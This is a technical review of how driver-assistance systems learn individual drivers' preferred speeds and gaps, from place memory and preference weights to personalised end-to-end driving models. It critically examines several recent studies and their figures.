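Set-speed changes need less processing, and the algorithm adopts them in full, without averaging. It first combines clicks of the lever that are less than 2 seconds apart, since five clicks of 1 km/h are one request for 5 km/h more. If the driver makes the change within 4 seconds of entering a new speed limit, the algorithm applies it to the whole section with that limit. Drivers often pass the sign before choosing their speed, so without this rule the car would begin the section at the wrong speed every time.

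### The simulator study

Schwager and colleagues tested the algorithm in a Porsche driving simulator with a moving platform. Forty-six employees took part and 43 completed the study with valid data. All of them regularly used driver assistance. The route was 4.5 km of winding country road, mostly with speed limits of 80 and 100 km/h, and took about three and a half minutes to drive.

After two practice drives, each person drove three times with the base system, correcting it freely in the first two drives and not at all in the third, and then rated it. They did the same with the learning version, which started from the corrections in the second base drive and updated its profile after every later drive. The researchers didn't tell them how the two versions differed. The simulated road had no other traffic, so every correction could count as a preference. The researchers therefore left out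 the automatic classifier, and the system learned from each correction immediately.

| Measure | Base system | Learning version |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speed profile (1 to 5) | 3.06 | 4.14 |
| Satisfaction with the number of interventions (1 to 5) | 3.14 | 4.23 |
| Share of time under any intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share of time under a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |
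| Share of time under a changed set speed | 39.8% | 12.4% |

Forty of the 43 people rated the learning version's speed profile higher, and 34 were more satisfied with that version overall. All the differences in the table are statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

The researchers' method of counting set-speed changes favours the learning version. With the base system, a changed set speed counted as an intervention for as long as it stayed in force. With the learning version, a change no longer counted once the system had stored it. The drop from 39.8 to 12.4 per cent therefore shows mainly that storing changes saves drivers from repeating them. The 46 per cent fall in pedal interventions is better evidence that drivers liked the profiles the algorithm computed.

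The fixed order is a more serious weakness. Everyone drove the base system first, because the learning version needed their corrections, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the simulator. Schwager expects this effect to be small, since people had completed five drives before their first rating, and adds that customers would also experience the two versions in this order. The order is therefore realistic, but the study can't separate the effect of the system's learning from that of the drivers' practice. A comparison group that drove the base system in both halves would have separated the two.

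The briefing may also have lowered the base system's ratings. Participants were told that both versions adapt to the driver, but the base system did not, so anyone who kept correcting it without effect had a reason to be annoyed.

Sessions lasted about an hour, too short to show whether corrections eventually stop. Corrections fell sharply after the first update but rose slightly between the first and second drives with the learning version. Some drivers said they had held back on the first drive to watch what the car did. One participant stopped correcting almost everywhere after the first update but kept pressing the accelerator where the speed limit rose, apparently because the averaged profile was still too cautious there. The steady halving in the worked example is therefore a calculation that nobody has yet confirmed over many drives.

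The study also found only weak evidence that fewer interventions make drivers more satisfied. Drivers who intervened less tended to give higher ratings, but the relationship could be due to chance (p = 0.096 for general satisfaction and 0.060 for satisfaction with the speed profile).

It is uncertain how far the results apply to other people and roads. Only Porsche staff could take part, for confidentiality, and they may judge a Porsche product differently than customers would. The route had no turns or roundabouts, because the platform can't rotate far enough to simulate them without a risk of motion sickness. Yet roundabouts were where drivers in the road study most wanted a different speed. Some evidence suggests that people drive similarly in such a simulator and on the road. Schwager cites Himmels and colleagues (2025), who compared a BMW simulator with a real country road and found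 that drivers switched off a similar assistant at the same places in both.

### Unexplained speeds and accidental corrections

The most common complaint, from twelve participants, was that the learning version gave no explanation for its behavior. The display could show both a speed limit and a set speed of 70 km/h while the car drove faster or slower because of a stored correction. Eight people wanted an icon or a short text in such cases. Several who preferred the learning version's speed profile still gave the base system a higher general rating, mainly for this reason. An explanation also matters for safety, since a driver supervising the car must be able to tell a learned speed from a fault.

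Four people made corrections by accident, for instance by pushing the lever the wrong way. The system learned these immediately, and the drivers found them irritating and hard to undo. The averaging rule makes an accidental pedal press particularly persistent. As an illustration, if a slip of the foot raises the speed by 20 km/h, the stored speed rises by 10 km/h and stays there if the driver does nothing. Each correction back to the original speed removes only half of the remaining error, so after two corrections the car is still 2.5 km/h too fast.

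Five participants found the learning version's driving too rough. Their recordings showed abrupt and inconsistent corrections, such as braking where they had accelerated on an earlier drive. The system had learned this behaviour from them.

Schwager and colleagues propose learning only from consistent corrections. A complete system would use the classifier to discard interventions that don't express a preference, collect the rest over several drives, and change the profile only where the driver keeps making the same correction. It could use the rule from the road study, which requires at least three passes and a correction on at least two-thirds of them. Schwager also suggests computing the first new profile from several corrections instead of one, which would even out abrupt corrections.

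This makes learning slower. A commuter who passes a place once a day in each direction would wait three working days for the first change instead of one. The count also has to start again after each change, because the earlier corrections were reactions to a speed the car no longer uses. If the system waits for three new passes before every update, going from 70 to 78.75 km/h takes nine working days. For the example driver, who commutes on 40 days, this is a reasonable delay to avoid learning from mistakes. However, nobody has tested the complete system with drivers, since the consistency rule comes from a car that never learned and the simulator version learned without it.

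A list of stored places that the driver can edit would help with both complaints. Tesla already has such a list for speed cameras where the driver has taught the car not to slow down, according to the release notes in Teslarati.

### When place memory is the right choice

Place memory suits preferences tied to a place the driver passes often, such as the speed through a certain roundabout, the braking point before a village or the space in the office car park. It needs only a few passes, and a mistake at one place doesn't affect the driving anywhere else. It also needs little storage. For illustration, twenty stretches of 200 metres, with one speed stored per metre, come to 4,000 numbers, or 8 kilobytes at two bytes each.

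Remembering corrections by place is a poor choice for anything that depends on other traffic. A driver who wants a longer time gap wants it behind any car, anywhere on the road.

If every driver corrects the car at the same spot, the map may be wrong there, and the maker should change it for everyone instead of storing the correction in each driver's personal memory. The road study contained one possible case, a roundabout where five drivers sped up on 94 per cent of their passes. Five drivers are too few to justify changing the map for a whole fleet, and 77 per cent of the places in the data had been visited by only one participant. A maker would need data from many customers' cars to find such places reliably.

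Stored speeds can also go out of date. A speed the driver taught the car in spring does not account for roadworks in summer. *Driving on Memory* (2026), which examines how well driving systems can plan from remembered information about a location, treats that information as a prior rather than an observation of the current scene. The system should therefore still slow down for what it detects on the road, and discard a stored speed when the speed limit or layout changes.

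Place memory doesn't help on new roads. After 40 hours, the example driver's car would have corrections stored for about 20 places. On a holiday trip along new roads, it would still drive exactly as shipped, even if the driver had sped up in every roundabout at home. Schwager recommends also testing general adjustments for each driver, such as a speed offset on all straight roads, because they are simpler and carry over more easily to unfamiliar routes.

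## Estimating a driver's preferences as numbers

A driver's preferred time gap or preference for gentle braking applies on every road, including roads the car has never driven. If a system can estimate such preferences as a few numbers, the example driver's car can use them from the start of the holiday trip instead of driving exactly as shipped. However, a wrong estimate also affects how the car drives on every road.

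### A weighted sum and a choice rule

Most of these methods describe preferences with a utility, which is a single score for how much a driver likes a stretch of driving:

U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature, something the car can measure, such as average speed, the hardest braking or the distance from the lane's centre. Each w is a preference weight, which sets how much that feature counts for this driver. Engineers choose the features and the system learns the weights. Utility is the planner's cost J with the sign reversed, so the trajectory planner can use the learned weights directly.

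People don't always pick the option they like better, especially when two options are close. The methods therefore add a choice rule, which gives the probability that the driver prefers ride A to ride B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U_A − U_B)))

When two rides have equal utility, the driver picks each with probability one half. The number β measures how reliably the driver picks the better ride. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so systems usually scale the weights to add up to one.

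Suppose ride A scores 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for comfort, and ride B scores 0.5 for speed and 0.8 for comfort. A driver who weights speed at 0.75 and comfort at 0.25 gets a utility of 0.775 from A and 0.575 from B. This driver picks A 55 per cent of the time if β is 1, 73 per cent if β is 5, and 98 per cent if β is 20.

Bayesian updating uses this rule to infer the weights from the driver's choices. Suppose the system considers it equally likely that it has this driver or one with the opposite weights. With β at 5, the driver who favours speed picks A 73 per cent of the time, and the driver who favours comfort picks it 27 per cent of the time. One choice of A multiplies the odds by 73/27, to 2.7 to 1 in favour of speed. Three such choices in a row bring the odds to 20 to 1, and a choice of B after that lowers them to 7.4 to 1. Real systems do the same with thousands of possible sets of weights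 instead of two.

### Estimating one time gap

The arithmetic is even simpler when the system estimates a single number directly. The figures here are illustrative, except for the rate of corrections. The prior, taken from other drivers, is a time gap of 1.8 seconds with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.4 seconds. A clean correction is one that the driver made voluntarily and that the system has adjusted to remove delay and exaggeration. Each clean correction measures the gap this driver wants, with an error SD of 0.5 seconds, and the measured gaps average 1.3 seconds.

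The system weights each piece of evidence by 1/SD², so the prior counts for 6.25 and each correction for 4. After n corrections:

estimate = (6.25 × 1.8 + 4n × 1.3) / (6.25 + 4n)

SD of the estimate = 1 / √(6.25 + 4n)

The driving time below uses the rate from the Porsche road study, about one gap correction every two hours.

| Corrections | Assisted driving | Estimated gap | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
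| 0 | 0 hours | 1.80 s | 0.40 s |
| 1 | 2 hours | 1.60 s | 0.31 s |
| 5 | 10 hours | 1.42 s | 0.20 s |
| 10 | 20 hours | 1.37 s | 0.15 s |
| 20 | 40 hours | 1.34 s | 0.11 s |
| 30 | 60 hours | 1.32 s | 0.09 s |

The first correction moves the estimate 39 per cent of the way towards what the driver did, and the tenth moves it only 9 per cent. A fixed step of 10 per cent, as in the simplest form of online learning, is too small at the start and about right after ten corrections. At 108 km/h, the remaining standard deviation of 0.15 seconds corresponds to 4.5 metres.

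A single gap may be too crude, because a driver may want more room in the rain or less in city traffic. If the system keeps separate gaps for wet and dry weather on city streets, country roads and motorways, it must learn six numbers. Thirty corrections spread evenly would give each situation five, and each estimate would have an SD of about 0.20 seconds, instead of 0.09 for a single gap. In practice the corrections won't be spread evenly, and the estimate for a situation without any stays at 1.8 seconds with an SD of 0.4. As a compromise, the system can learn one overall gap plus a small adjustment for each situation, so that a correction on a dry motorway also shifts the estimate for a wet one.

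The calculation also assumes that the corrections are independent. Suppose the first ten come from only two trips, five on each, and the driver's mood shifts all the corrections on a trip by the same amount, which varies between trips with an SD of 0.3 seconds. The SD of the estimate after ten corrections is then 0.22 seconds instead of 0.15. A system that ignores this will underestimate its uncertainty, for example after a single morning when the driver was in a hurry.

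### Inferring weights from driving

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights from recorded driving. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, which is another name for utility, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most of it. The inverse method starts with the behaviour and searches for the reward that best explains it. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), a study of small vehicles that travel in pairs, uses a common version:

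1. Take one recorded moment and let the planner generate all the paths it would consider from there.
2. Score every path on every feature.
3. Treat the path closest to what the driver did over the next 3 seconds as the driver's choice.
4. Repeat for many moments, and find the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

The last step needs the choice rule for more than two options, which sets the probability of path i to exp(βUᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(βUⱼ) over all paths j. When the published figures are converted from logarithms, the fitted weights gave a typical recorded choice a probability of about 3.5 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for equal weights and 0.8 per cent for a random pick.

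Weights that explain a driver's individual choices may still produce bad driving. In this study, the vehicles could swap sides or spin in place, faults that build up over a run and don't show in any single 3-second choice. The researchers therefore replaced several fitted weights before using the planner. A carmaker that learns weights automatically for each customer can't have an engineer correct them by hand.

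### Systems from 2022 to 2024

Much of the early work learned from manual driving, and Schwager and colleagues criticise it for personalising only once.

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to everyday driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They divided speed and distance to the car ahead into five ranges each and learned one weight for each of the 25 combinations. One driver's highest weight was for driving at 28 to 33 metres a second, 24 to 48 metres behind the car ahead. The weights of 42 drivers fell into four groups, which can serve as priors for a new driver with little data. With six, eight or nine stretches of car-following, each at least 30 seconds long, the method put six of the seven new drivers (85.7 per cent) into the right group. With fewer than six stretches,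 accuracy was below 60 per cent.

A year later, a team from the University of California, Riverside, and Toyota added live feedback. Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control*, first used inverse reinforcement learning on manual driving to fill a table with a preferred gap for each speed. The driver then corrected the active system with the pedals. After each correction, the system did the following:

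1. It ignored the correction if it was very short, or if the two cars' speeds still differed too much when it ended.
2. It took the gap at the end as the one the driver wanted. If the car was still closing in, it estimated the gap the driver was coasting towards.
3. It wrote that gap into the table and averaged it with the entries for nearby speeds.
4. It kept every entry between a minimum and a maximum time gap.

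Five people tested the system in 5-minute runs on a simulator with a game steering wheel. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gaussian Process Regression-based Real-time Framework* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) replaced the averaging in step 3 with Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth curve through the new correction and points sampled from the old table. The method samples fewer old points near the correction, so the correction has the most influence there.

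| Starting gap | Live learning | Time on the pedals | Pedal presses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver picks 1, 3 or 4 s | None | 20.3% | 10.7 |
| Driver picks 1, 3 or 4 s | Averaging | 8.2% | 6.3 |
| Driver picks 1, 3 or 4 s | Gaussian process | 9.5% | 4.6 |
| Learned from manual driving | None | 14.5% | 6.4 |
| Learned from manual driving | Averaging | 7.5% | 4.1 |
| Learned from manual driving | Gaussian process | 5.9% | 4.3 |

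The first paper's main result, a reduction of up to 62.8 per cent in driver intervention, is the average fall in time on the pedals. The number of presses fell by 62.2 per cent. Most of the fall in pedal time came from live learning, which reduced pedal time from 20.3 to 8.2 per cent even without manual driving data. Learning from manual driving alone reduced it only to 14.5 per cent.

The comparison makes the learning systems look better than they are, because the standard system had no setting between 1 and 3 seconds, so a driver who wanted 2 seconds had to keep correcting it. The gain was also smaller in new traffic. Calculations from the individual results show that the full system with averaging cut pedal time by 74 per cent on the speed pattern used in the manual runs, but by 48 per cent on a new one. One driver's pedal time rose from 6.7 to 11.2 per cent on the new pattern.

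Ran, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Online Personalized Preference Learning Method Based on In-Formative Query*, asked drivers about their preferences instead of watching them. Their lane-centring system could take a bend in 30 ways, combining ten paths with three speed profiles. A ride's utility was a weighted sum of safety, comfort and efficiency, each calculated from three measurements of the ride. The driver compared each new ride with the best one so far. The driver could also answer "can't tell", whose likelihood was P(A over B) × P(B over A), which is highest when the two utilities are equal.

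The system updated the weights by Bayes' rule after each answer. If the new weights still failed to predict that answer, it raised β, in effect treating the driver as more reliable. It mostly tried the ride it expected the driver to like best, with some random picks early on. It stopped once its top choice had matched the driver's favourite three times in a row, after a minimum of four comparisons.

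The 29 participants needed 11.1 comparisons on average. Without a model, finding the favourite among 30 rides this way takes 29 comparisons, so the weighted sum removed the need for well over half of them. One person gave conflicting answers and needed 27. For six others the system stopped within seven comparisons, after an early lucky pick, and may have missed a ride they would have liked better.

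The final weights correctly predicted 85 per cent of the answers, but the system had learned the weights from those same answers. In a stronger test, people later rated the rides that the model ranked first, second, fifteenth and last. Average ratings fell in that order, and the difference at each step was significant. The scores for efficiency alone failed the same test. All the learning and testing took place in one simulated bend without traffic, so the study doesn't show that the weights work elsewhere.

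Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), at the same university, Tongji in Shanghai, also stopped assuming that people want to be driven the way they drive. In *A Method to Develop the Driver-Adaptive Lane-Keeping Assistance System*, they measured how test drivers drove and separately had them evaluate the lane-keeping assistance, so that the system could learn from what they liked.

*Accelerating the Evolution of Personalized Automated Lane Change through Lesson Learning* (Hu, Lei and colleagues, 2024) uses takeovers to adapt lane changes to the driver. Each time the driver takes over, the system learns which positions relative to nearby cars are likely to lead to a takeover. It plans only within the remaining positions, called the perceived safe zone. It then generates a lane change through the middle of that zone and corrects the planner's weights so that this manoeuvre scores well.

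The system was tested only with three simulated drivers. It needed an average of 13.8 takeovers, with a range of 6 to 26, before the driver stopped taking over. Starting with experience from earlier situations made learning 24 per cent faster, and each update took 0.08 seconds. Each simulated driver had fixed preferences, such as a time gap of 1.76 seconds and a lane change lasting 2.5 seconds for the cautious one. These preferences never changed, and the driver always took over when a manoeuvre did not match them. The method also shares a weakness of Expert Intervention Learning, since it treats the absence of a takeover as approval.

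### Learning during the drive and from overrides

A 2025 system from South Korea fits only two numbers and runs on a production-type control unit. Oak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Personalized Car-Following Control With Online Parameter Adaptation*, worked on electric cars that slow down behind other vehicles by recovering energy through the motor. The desired distance is

d = d₀ + τv + b(Δv)²

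where d₀ is a minimum distance, v is the car's speed and Δv is how fast it is closing in. The driver's numbers are τ, in seconds, and b, which adds room when the car ahead is much slower. Take a minimum of 10 metres, τ of 0.7 and b of 1.1. At 60 km/h the car then keeps 22 metres behind a vehicle at the same speed, but wants 49 metres when it is closing in at 5 metres a second.

The system learns only from moments when the driver's wish is fairly clear. If the driver brakes, it waits until the pedal pressure and the deceleration are steady and takes the distance at that point. If the driver accelerates, it takes the distance at which the pedal comes up. When the closing speed is large relative to the car's own speed, it updates b, and otherwise τ. The update comes from a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating changing quantities from noisy measurements:

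new value = old value + K × (observed distance − predicted distance)

K is large while the estimate is uncertain and shrinks as evidence accumulates. For a single fixed number, this is the same update as in the time-gap example. Oak and colleagues add forgetting factors, which increase the uncertainty before each update so that K never shrinks to zero. Increasing the variance (the SD squared) in the time-gap example by 11 per cent before each correction, for instance, would make the step settle at a tenth of the remaining difference. The estimate could then follow a driver whose taste changes, but it would never become as precise as in the table.

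In simulation, a virtual driver braked 35 to 50 per cent less after the update and used the accelerator 50 to 88 per cent less. This was an easy test, because the virtual driver's preferences followed the same formula as the controller. The real-car evidence is more interesting but limited. In the published braking example, the difference between the desired and actual distance fell from over 15 metres to under 1 metre. All five drivers in a blind test reported a more comfortable distance, though the paper gives no ratings.

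Xu, Adouane and colleagues moved from following to overtaking in *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides* (September 2026), which Renault partly funded. One experienced commuter drove a Renault Austral on a French motorway. On one round trip the driver had to leave the speed to the cruise control, on another he or she drove manually, and on a third he or she could press the accelerator whenever the car was too slow. The researchers trained their model on 140 overtakes, 88 manual and 52 with an override.

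Their method first sorts the recorded accelerations into three typical curves: strong, moderate and almost flat. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then picks a curve from 11 measurements made before or at the start of the overtake. These include the car's speed, the distance ahead and how far the car is below its target speed. A small neural network then adjusts the curve to the situation. Unlike the Kalman filter, the method trains on a finished set of recordings and doesn't update after each override.

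The forest picked the right curve for 25 of the 28 test overtakes (89 per cent). Always guessing the most common curve would have been right about 46 per cent of the time. The neural network reduced the average error by only 5 per cent, so most of the accuracy comes from the choice of curve. When the driver would probably have overridden the cruise control, the predicted acceleration started earlier than the car's own and was smoother than the driver's. No one has yet driven with it, although a simulator study has begun.

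In the recordings, this driver passed with almost no acceleration in 61 of 88 overtakes driven by hand, usually arriving with speed to spare, but in only 3 of 52 overtakes with an override. The comparison is uneven because the 52 exclude overtakes that the driver left to the cruise control. Still, it suggests that many overrides made up for speed the cruise control had already lost behind the slower car. Such a driver might prefer a car that pulls out sooner to one that accelerates harder, but a system trained only on the overrides would learn a preference for harder acceleration.

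### Asking questions or waiting for corrections

A question and a correction can be about equally informative. In the time-gap example, the first correction provides 0.36 bits. A yes-or-no question provides 0.39 bits if both answers are equally likely beforehand and the driver answers correctly 85 per cent of the time. Both become less informative as the estimate improves. The tenth correction provides only 0.07 bits, and questions become harder to answer as the two options get closer.

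The system learns faster from questions than from corrections, mainly because it chooses when to ask and what to ask about. The example driver corrects the time gap once every two hours, while Ran and colleagues' system collected its 11 comparisons in a single experiment. Questions can also cover differences too small to prompt a correction.

The burden on the driver is much greater. Ran and colleagues' participants answered four questions about each comparison, or about 44 in all, after practising on four other pairs of rides. They didn't have to steer, and the car drove at 15 km/h between bends to give them time to think. A commuter supervising a car in traffic has none of these advantages and has to remember how the previous ride felt. Earlier work on robots often needed about 100 questions, which Ran and colleagues consider unacceptable for drivers. They suggest that a product should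 stop asking as soon as the driver is satisfied and continue only on request.

Instead of asking questions, a car might measure how its occupants feel. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, compare pairs of drives, each up to a minute long, by the passenger's average emotion score. From these comparisons, they use Bayesian updating to learn weights for speed, comfort and motion sickness, while keeping the weight on collision risk fixed. So far they have used only simulated passengers and emotions. A system using a real camera would have to distinguish annoyance with the car from other annoyance, such as with a phone call.

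For a car in ordinary use, learning from corrections is a better default than asking questions, since drivers make corrections anyway. A question is worth the interruption when the corrections have two possible explanations that call for different behaviour. For example, after the driver has overridden it several times behind slow lorries, the car could ask once, when parked, whether the driver would like it to change lanes earlier or accelerate harder.

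### When the features leave something out

More data can't fix a utility that lacks a feature the driver cares about. Suppose a driver wants a gap of 1.1 seconds in dense traffic, to stop others cutting in, and 1.9 seconds on an open road. The system has no feature for traffic density, so it stores a single gap. After ten corrections in each condition, with the same illustrative prior and noise as before, its estimate is 1.52 seconds with an SD of 0.11. That is wrong by about 0.4 seconds in both conditions, nearly four times the SD. Further corrections would shrink the SD without removing the error.

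This driver keeps shortening the gap in traffic and lengthening it on the open road. A system can detect this pattern if it records traffic density with each correction, even when the utility doesn't use density. If corrections in one condition still go in the same direction after the estimate has settled, the utility is probably missing a feature.

The system may also attribute the effect of a feature it doesn't measure to one it does. If a driver slows down on rough roads and the system can't measure roughness, it infers that the driver wants lower speeds, and the car then drives too slowly on smooth roads as well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their 11 measurements leave out the shape of the road, so if a driver accelerates less before a bend, the system has to attribute the difference to something else, such as speed or distance.

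A weighted sum can misrepresent a passenger's preferences even when it includes the right features. One of Mo and colleagues' simulated passengers, Zoey, likes speed until her motion sickness reaches 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and from there on finds the ride unbearable. In a weighted sum, enough extra speed can always offset a little more sickness, but for Zoey no amount of speed does so past that point. The researchers approximated the limit by giving all passengers a sickness penalty that rises steeply just below it. The learned weights improved the average emotion score in seven of nine test cases, and the paper names threshold-sensitive preferences like Zoey's as a limitation. A planner could instead treat the limit as a constraint, but a passenger would have to feel sick before the limit could be located.

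Each added feature needs a weight, and each weight needs evidence, so the model can't include every feature that might matter. Forty hours of driving produce about 20 corrections of the time gap, enough to estimate one number or perhaps a few. A neural driver embedding avoids choosing the features by hand, but learning what its numbers mean takes data from many other drivers. For a preference that shows up only at certain places, it is simpler to combine the general numbers with a memory of places. The numbers set the speed and gap on every road, and the place memory stores whatever the driver still corrects at a particular bend.

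## Personalising a large driving model

Place memory and preference weights both need a planner with a speed profile or cost function that the system can edit. An end-to-end network has neither, and nor does a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and words (such as "I'm late for work") and outputs driving actions. Engineers can still adapt such a model to one driver by retraining part of it on that driver's data (per-driver fine-tuning), adding a driver embedding as an input, or looking up text records of the driver's earlier trips and including them in the model's instructions (retrieved memory).

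| | Per-driver fine-tuning | Driver embedding | Retrieved memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored for each driver | A retrained copy of part of the network | A short list of numbers | Text records of requests, situations and feedback |
| Computed in the car | The shared network with this driver's part swapped in | The shared network with one more input | A search for similar records, then a language model that takes them as input |
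| New driver | Base behaviour until there is enough data to train on | A usable embedding at once, if an encoder can compute one from what the maker knows about the driver | Base behaviour until the first records exist |

Storage is not an obstacle if the maker trains only an embedding or a small part of the network for each driver, rather than the whole network. For example, an embedding of 256 numbers takes 512 bytes at two bytes per number, and a retrained part with 10 million parameters takes 10 megabytes at one byte per parameter.

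Software updates are a bigger problem because an embedding or a retrained part works only with the network it was trained with. A maker that ships a new base system has to recompute them for every driver. Text records remain usable after an update, although the new model may respond to the same text differently.

### Style classes and individual drivers

The simplest extra input is a style label, which isn't specific to any driver. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues labelled nearly 30,000 real driving scenes from Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative. Each scene first got two labels, one from rules about speed, acceleration and distance, and one from a vision-language model that processed the video. A scene counted as aggressive if either label was aggressive, as conservative only if both were conservative, and otherwise as normal. People checked the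 doubtful cases. The final label was normal for about 80 per cent of the scenes.

The researchers fed the label into four driving networks as three numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0. Three of the networks improved. The best, DiffusionDrive, rose from 79.3 to 84.1 on a combined score for safety, progress and comfort, and its average error against the human driver's path fell by 14 per cent.

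Most of the gain in the score did not depend on the correct style label. When the researchers gave this network the same label in every scene, it still scored between 83.0 and 83.9, so the correct label added about one point at most. The rest of the gain may come from the layers they added to process the label.

The labels also describe the driving in each scene rather than the person driving. The data don't identify the drivers, and the same person can be aggressive in one clip and conservative in the next. With three classes, each label conveys at most 1.6 bits, less than a choice among Tesla's five speed profiles. Hao and colleagues tried finer levels, but these were often ambiguous or overlapped. A network can learn from such data what brisk driving looks like at a junction, but not how briskly the example driver wants to drive there.

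### Drive My Way: an embedding from a questionnaire

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) gives each driver a separate embedding. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The scenarios covered overtaking, merging, junctions, and pedestrians or cars that suddenly get in the way.

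The system builds on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model with about a billion parameters. The researchers personalised it in four steps:

1. They trained two encoders together. One turns the text of a driver's questionnaire into an embedding, and the other turns a short stretch of driving (images, the car's motion and the driver's actions) into an embedding of the same length.
2. They froze the questionnaire encoder and fed its embedding into the driving model, next to the camera image, the route and any spoken instruction.
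3. They added a decoder that picks a small change in speed and a small change in steering. The car carries out the base action plus this correction.
4. They fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer its action came to what the driver had done.

The first step uses contrastive learning, which pulls a driver's two embeddings together and pushes those of different drivers apart. For one stretch of driving, training minimises

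loss = −log( exp(s_own / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ) )

Here sⱼ is the similarity between the driving and driver j's questionnaire, s_own is the similarity to the driver's own questionnaire, and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. With three drivers and a τ of 0.1, the loss is 0.05 if the driving has a similarity of 0.8 to the driver's own questionnaire and 0.5 and 0.2 to the others. If the 0.8 and the 0.5 are swapped, so that the driving matches another driver's questionnaire best, the loss is 3.05.

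The fourth step uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each situation, the model generates four possible actions, and the method compares each one's reward with the average of the four:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / SD of the rewards

For example, rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes the first two actions more likely and the last two less likely. This step also retrains the part that plans the base action, so the model differs from SimLingo by more than the small correction. The result is still one model for all drivers.

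A model could earn a fair reward by ignoring the embedding and driving like an average person. To prevent this, the researchers also trained it with the embedding of the least similar driver and rescaled the recorded action to match. (The scaling ratio in the paper seems to be upside down, since it would turn a cautious driver's action into an even gentler one for a brisk driver.)

For the main test, the researchers trained the model on 25 drivers and held out five. They sorted drivers into groups by their recorded driving, let the model drive 12 routes with each person's embedding, and counted how often the model's driving fell into that person's group. Ten evaluators also rated from 1 to 10 how closely it resembled the person's own driving. The comparison method, by Surmann and colleagues (2025), takes a driver's preferences for speed and comfort as numerical inputs.

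| Driver | Used in training | Routes in the right group | Same, comparison method | Similarity rating | Same, comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Yes | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 8.7 | 5.1 |
| D2 | Yes | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| D3 | No | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| D4 | No | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

The supplement lists ten drivers, including these four, with between 8 and 12 routes in the right group and an average of 10.2.

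The model did almost as well for the two new drivers, which is encouraging, but the difference is only one route per person, too small to show much either way. The result also depends on details of the encoder. With a simpler summary of the questionnaire text, the two new drivers' scores fell to 3 and 6 routes out of 12. Since each group contains similar drivers, a high score means that the car drives like the right kind of person, but not necessarily like this one. The evaluators' ratings come closer to testing individual style. But both measures reward copying how someone drives by hand, and many people want to be driven a little more defensively than they drive themselves.

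For the example driver, the main limitation is that the embedding depends only on the questionnaire. Forty hours of corrections would leave it unchanged, and two people with the same answers would get the same driving style. Hao and colleagues say that inferring style from user profiles in the real world is an open challenge. The second encoder already turns driving into an embedding of the same kind, which a car could use in place of the questionnaire's, but Wang and colleagues used that encoder only for training.

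The model also follows short-term instructions. The researchers wrote nine for each scenario, covering three styles at three levels of directness. A language model proposed weights for safety, efficiency and comfort under each instruction, and experts reviewed them. Aggressive instructions raised the efficiency score by 18.8 per cent compared with conservative ones, while the increase for plain SimLingo was 3.7 per cent. The model successfully completed 67.4 per cent of routes with aggressive instructions and 71.6 per cent with conservative ones. Part of the difference in style comes from accepting a shorter time to collision, so an impatient remark reduces a safety margin as well as changing comfort. All the driving took place in the simulator.

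### Person2Drive: retraining the last part of the network

In *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) learned each person's style from their driving. Their Person2Drive platform contains 55 hours of simulated driving by 50 people, or about 66 minutes each. Everyone drove the same four routes, each about a kilometre long, repeating two of them eight times each and the other two twice each. The repetition makes it possible to separate a person's style from the variation between their drives.

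The researchers described style with ten measures, chosen because they differed most between drivers. Candidates that scored high included the time to collision, lane changes per kilometre and forward acceleration. To compare two sets of drives, they used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are:

MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

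style score = 1 / (1 + MMD)

Two identical sets have an MMD of 0 and a score of 1. Different drives by the same person scored 0.941 on average, and drives by different people scored 0.681.

Personalisation starts from DiffusionDrive, a driving model trained on general driving data. A small network, the style reward model, then learns to estimate the ten measures from a path and a bird's-eye view of the surroundings. The researchers then fine-tune DiffusionDrive for each person so that the estimated style of its paths comes closer to the style of the person's own. They change only the last part of the model, the trajectory head, which outputs the path. The parts that recognise roads and other vehicles stay the same.

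| | Base model | Fine-tuned directly on the driver's paths | Fine-tuned with the style reward model | Drivers whose score rose with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0.6410 | 0.6425 | 0.6465 | 84% |
| Route 2 | 0.6894 | 0.7095 | 0.7135 | 76% |
| Average | 0.6652 | 0.6760 | 0.6800 | |

The gains are statistically significant (p < 0.001) but very small. After fine-tuning, the car's driving was about as similar to its driver's (0.680) as one person's driving is to a stranger's (0.681). Fine-tuning closed about 5 per cent of the gap between the base model and the driver's own consistency of 0.941. This comparison is rough because the scores for people may cover a different mix of routes.

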